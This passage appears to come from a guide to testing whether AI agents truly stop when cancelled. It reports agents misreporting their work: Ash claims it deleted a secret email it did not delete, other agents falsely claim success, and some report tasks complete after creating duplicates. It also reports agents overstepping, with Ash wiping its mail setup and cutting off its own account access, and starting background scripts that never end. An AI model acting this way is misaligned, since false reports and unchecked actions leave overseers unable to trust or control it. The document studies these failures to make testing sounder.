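| Liu | No | No | No |
| Deng and colleagues | No | No | Partly; they check that the new plan doesn't repeat finished work |
| Li | Only requests already on their way | No | Yes, but the agent keeps running |

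The experiment on who may release an agent from a promise checked whether the assistant informed the person it had made the promise to, but the researchers never stopped the assistant. It is still unknown how often people relying on an agent find out in time that it has stopped.

### Evidence that can mislead the tester

**The agent's own report.** In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026), twenty researchers tried to break a group of OpenClaw agents that had their own email accounts. One researcher emailed a fictional password to an agent called Ash, asked it to keep the password secret, and later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it suggested resetting its whole email setup, and the researcher approved. Ash reported that the reset was complete and that it had deleted the secret, but it had wiped only the mail setup on its own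 machine. Its owner found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website. Ash could no longer check the mailbox because it had also cut off its own access to the account.

False reports are common in more controlled tests too. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that on *AppWorld*, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, 75.8% of failures by agents that explicitly signal completion came with a false claim of success. A language model judge may not help, because the judges tended to treat a long series of actions as evidence of success. In Li's experiment, agents reported the task complete in 90% of the trials in which they had created a duplicate. The tester should therefore check the provider's log even when the agent's report looks thorough.

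Khan tested six widely used toolkits for building agents, using small programs with no language model. In every toolkit, Khan found a setup in which a tool's action took effect after the toolkit had reported the run as cancelled, often because the tool was running on a separate thread that the cancellation didn't interrupt. Three of the toolkits cancelled cleanly when the tool was written to be interruptible, so testing them only with such tools would miss the problem.

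Agents can also leave other programs running. When a researcher asked Ash to keep monitoring a file, it started two background scripts with no end condition and announced "Setup Complete". *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) therefore uses a broader definition of a standstill, which covers actions that a service has already accepted, triggers from the revoked authority, and messages still passing between services. The tester should look for all of these before recording that nothing is pending.

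A mocked tool imitates a real service, usually by replying at once. The tools in *AgentAbstain* always give the same output for the same input, and those in Liu's experiment record changes only in the computer's memory. Such tools make results easy to repeat but leave out requests that take effect late. Testing Li's strongest models only with lost replies would have revealed almost no duplicates.

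A mock can also make waiting look safer than it is. Li's simulated Sent folder takes two minutes to show a new email, and a late request takes 90 seconds to go through. An agent that searches the folder two minutes after an error finds nothing, even though the email has been sent. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending a late request created a duplicate.

Li chose those delays, and a real provider's may be shorter or much longer. The association should run some of its stops through its own mail provider, using test mailboxes as recipients, and adjust the simulated delays to match those it observes.
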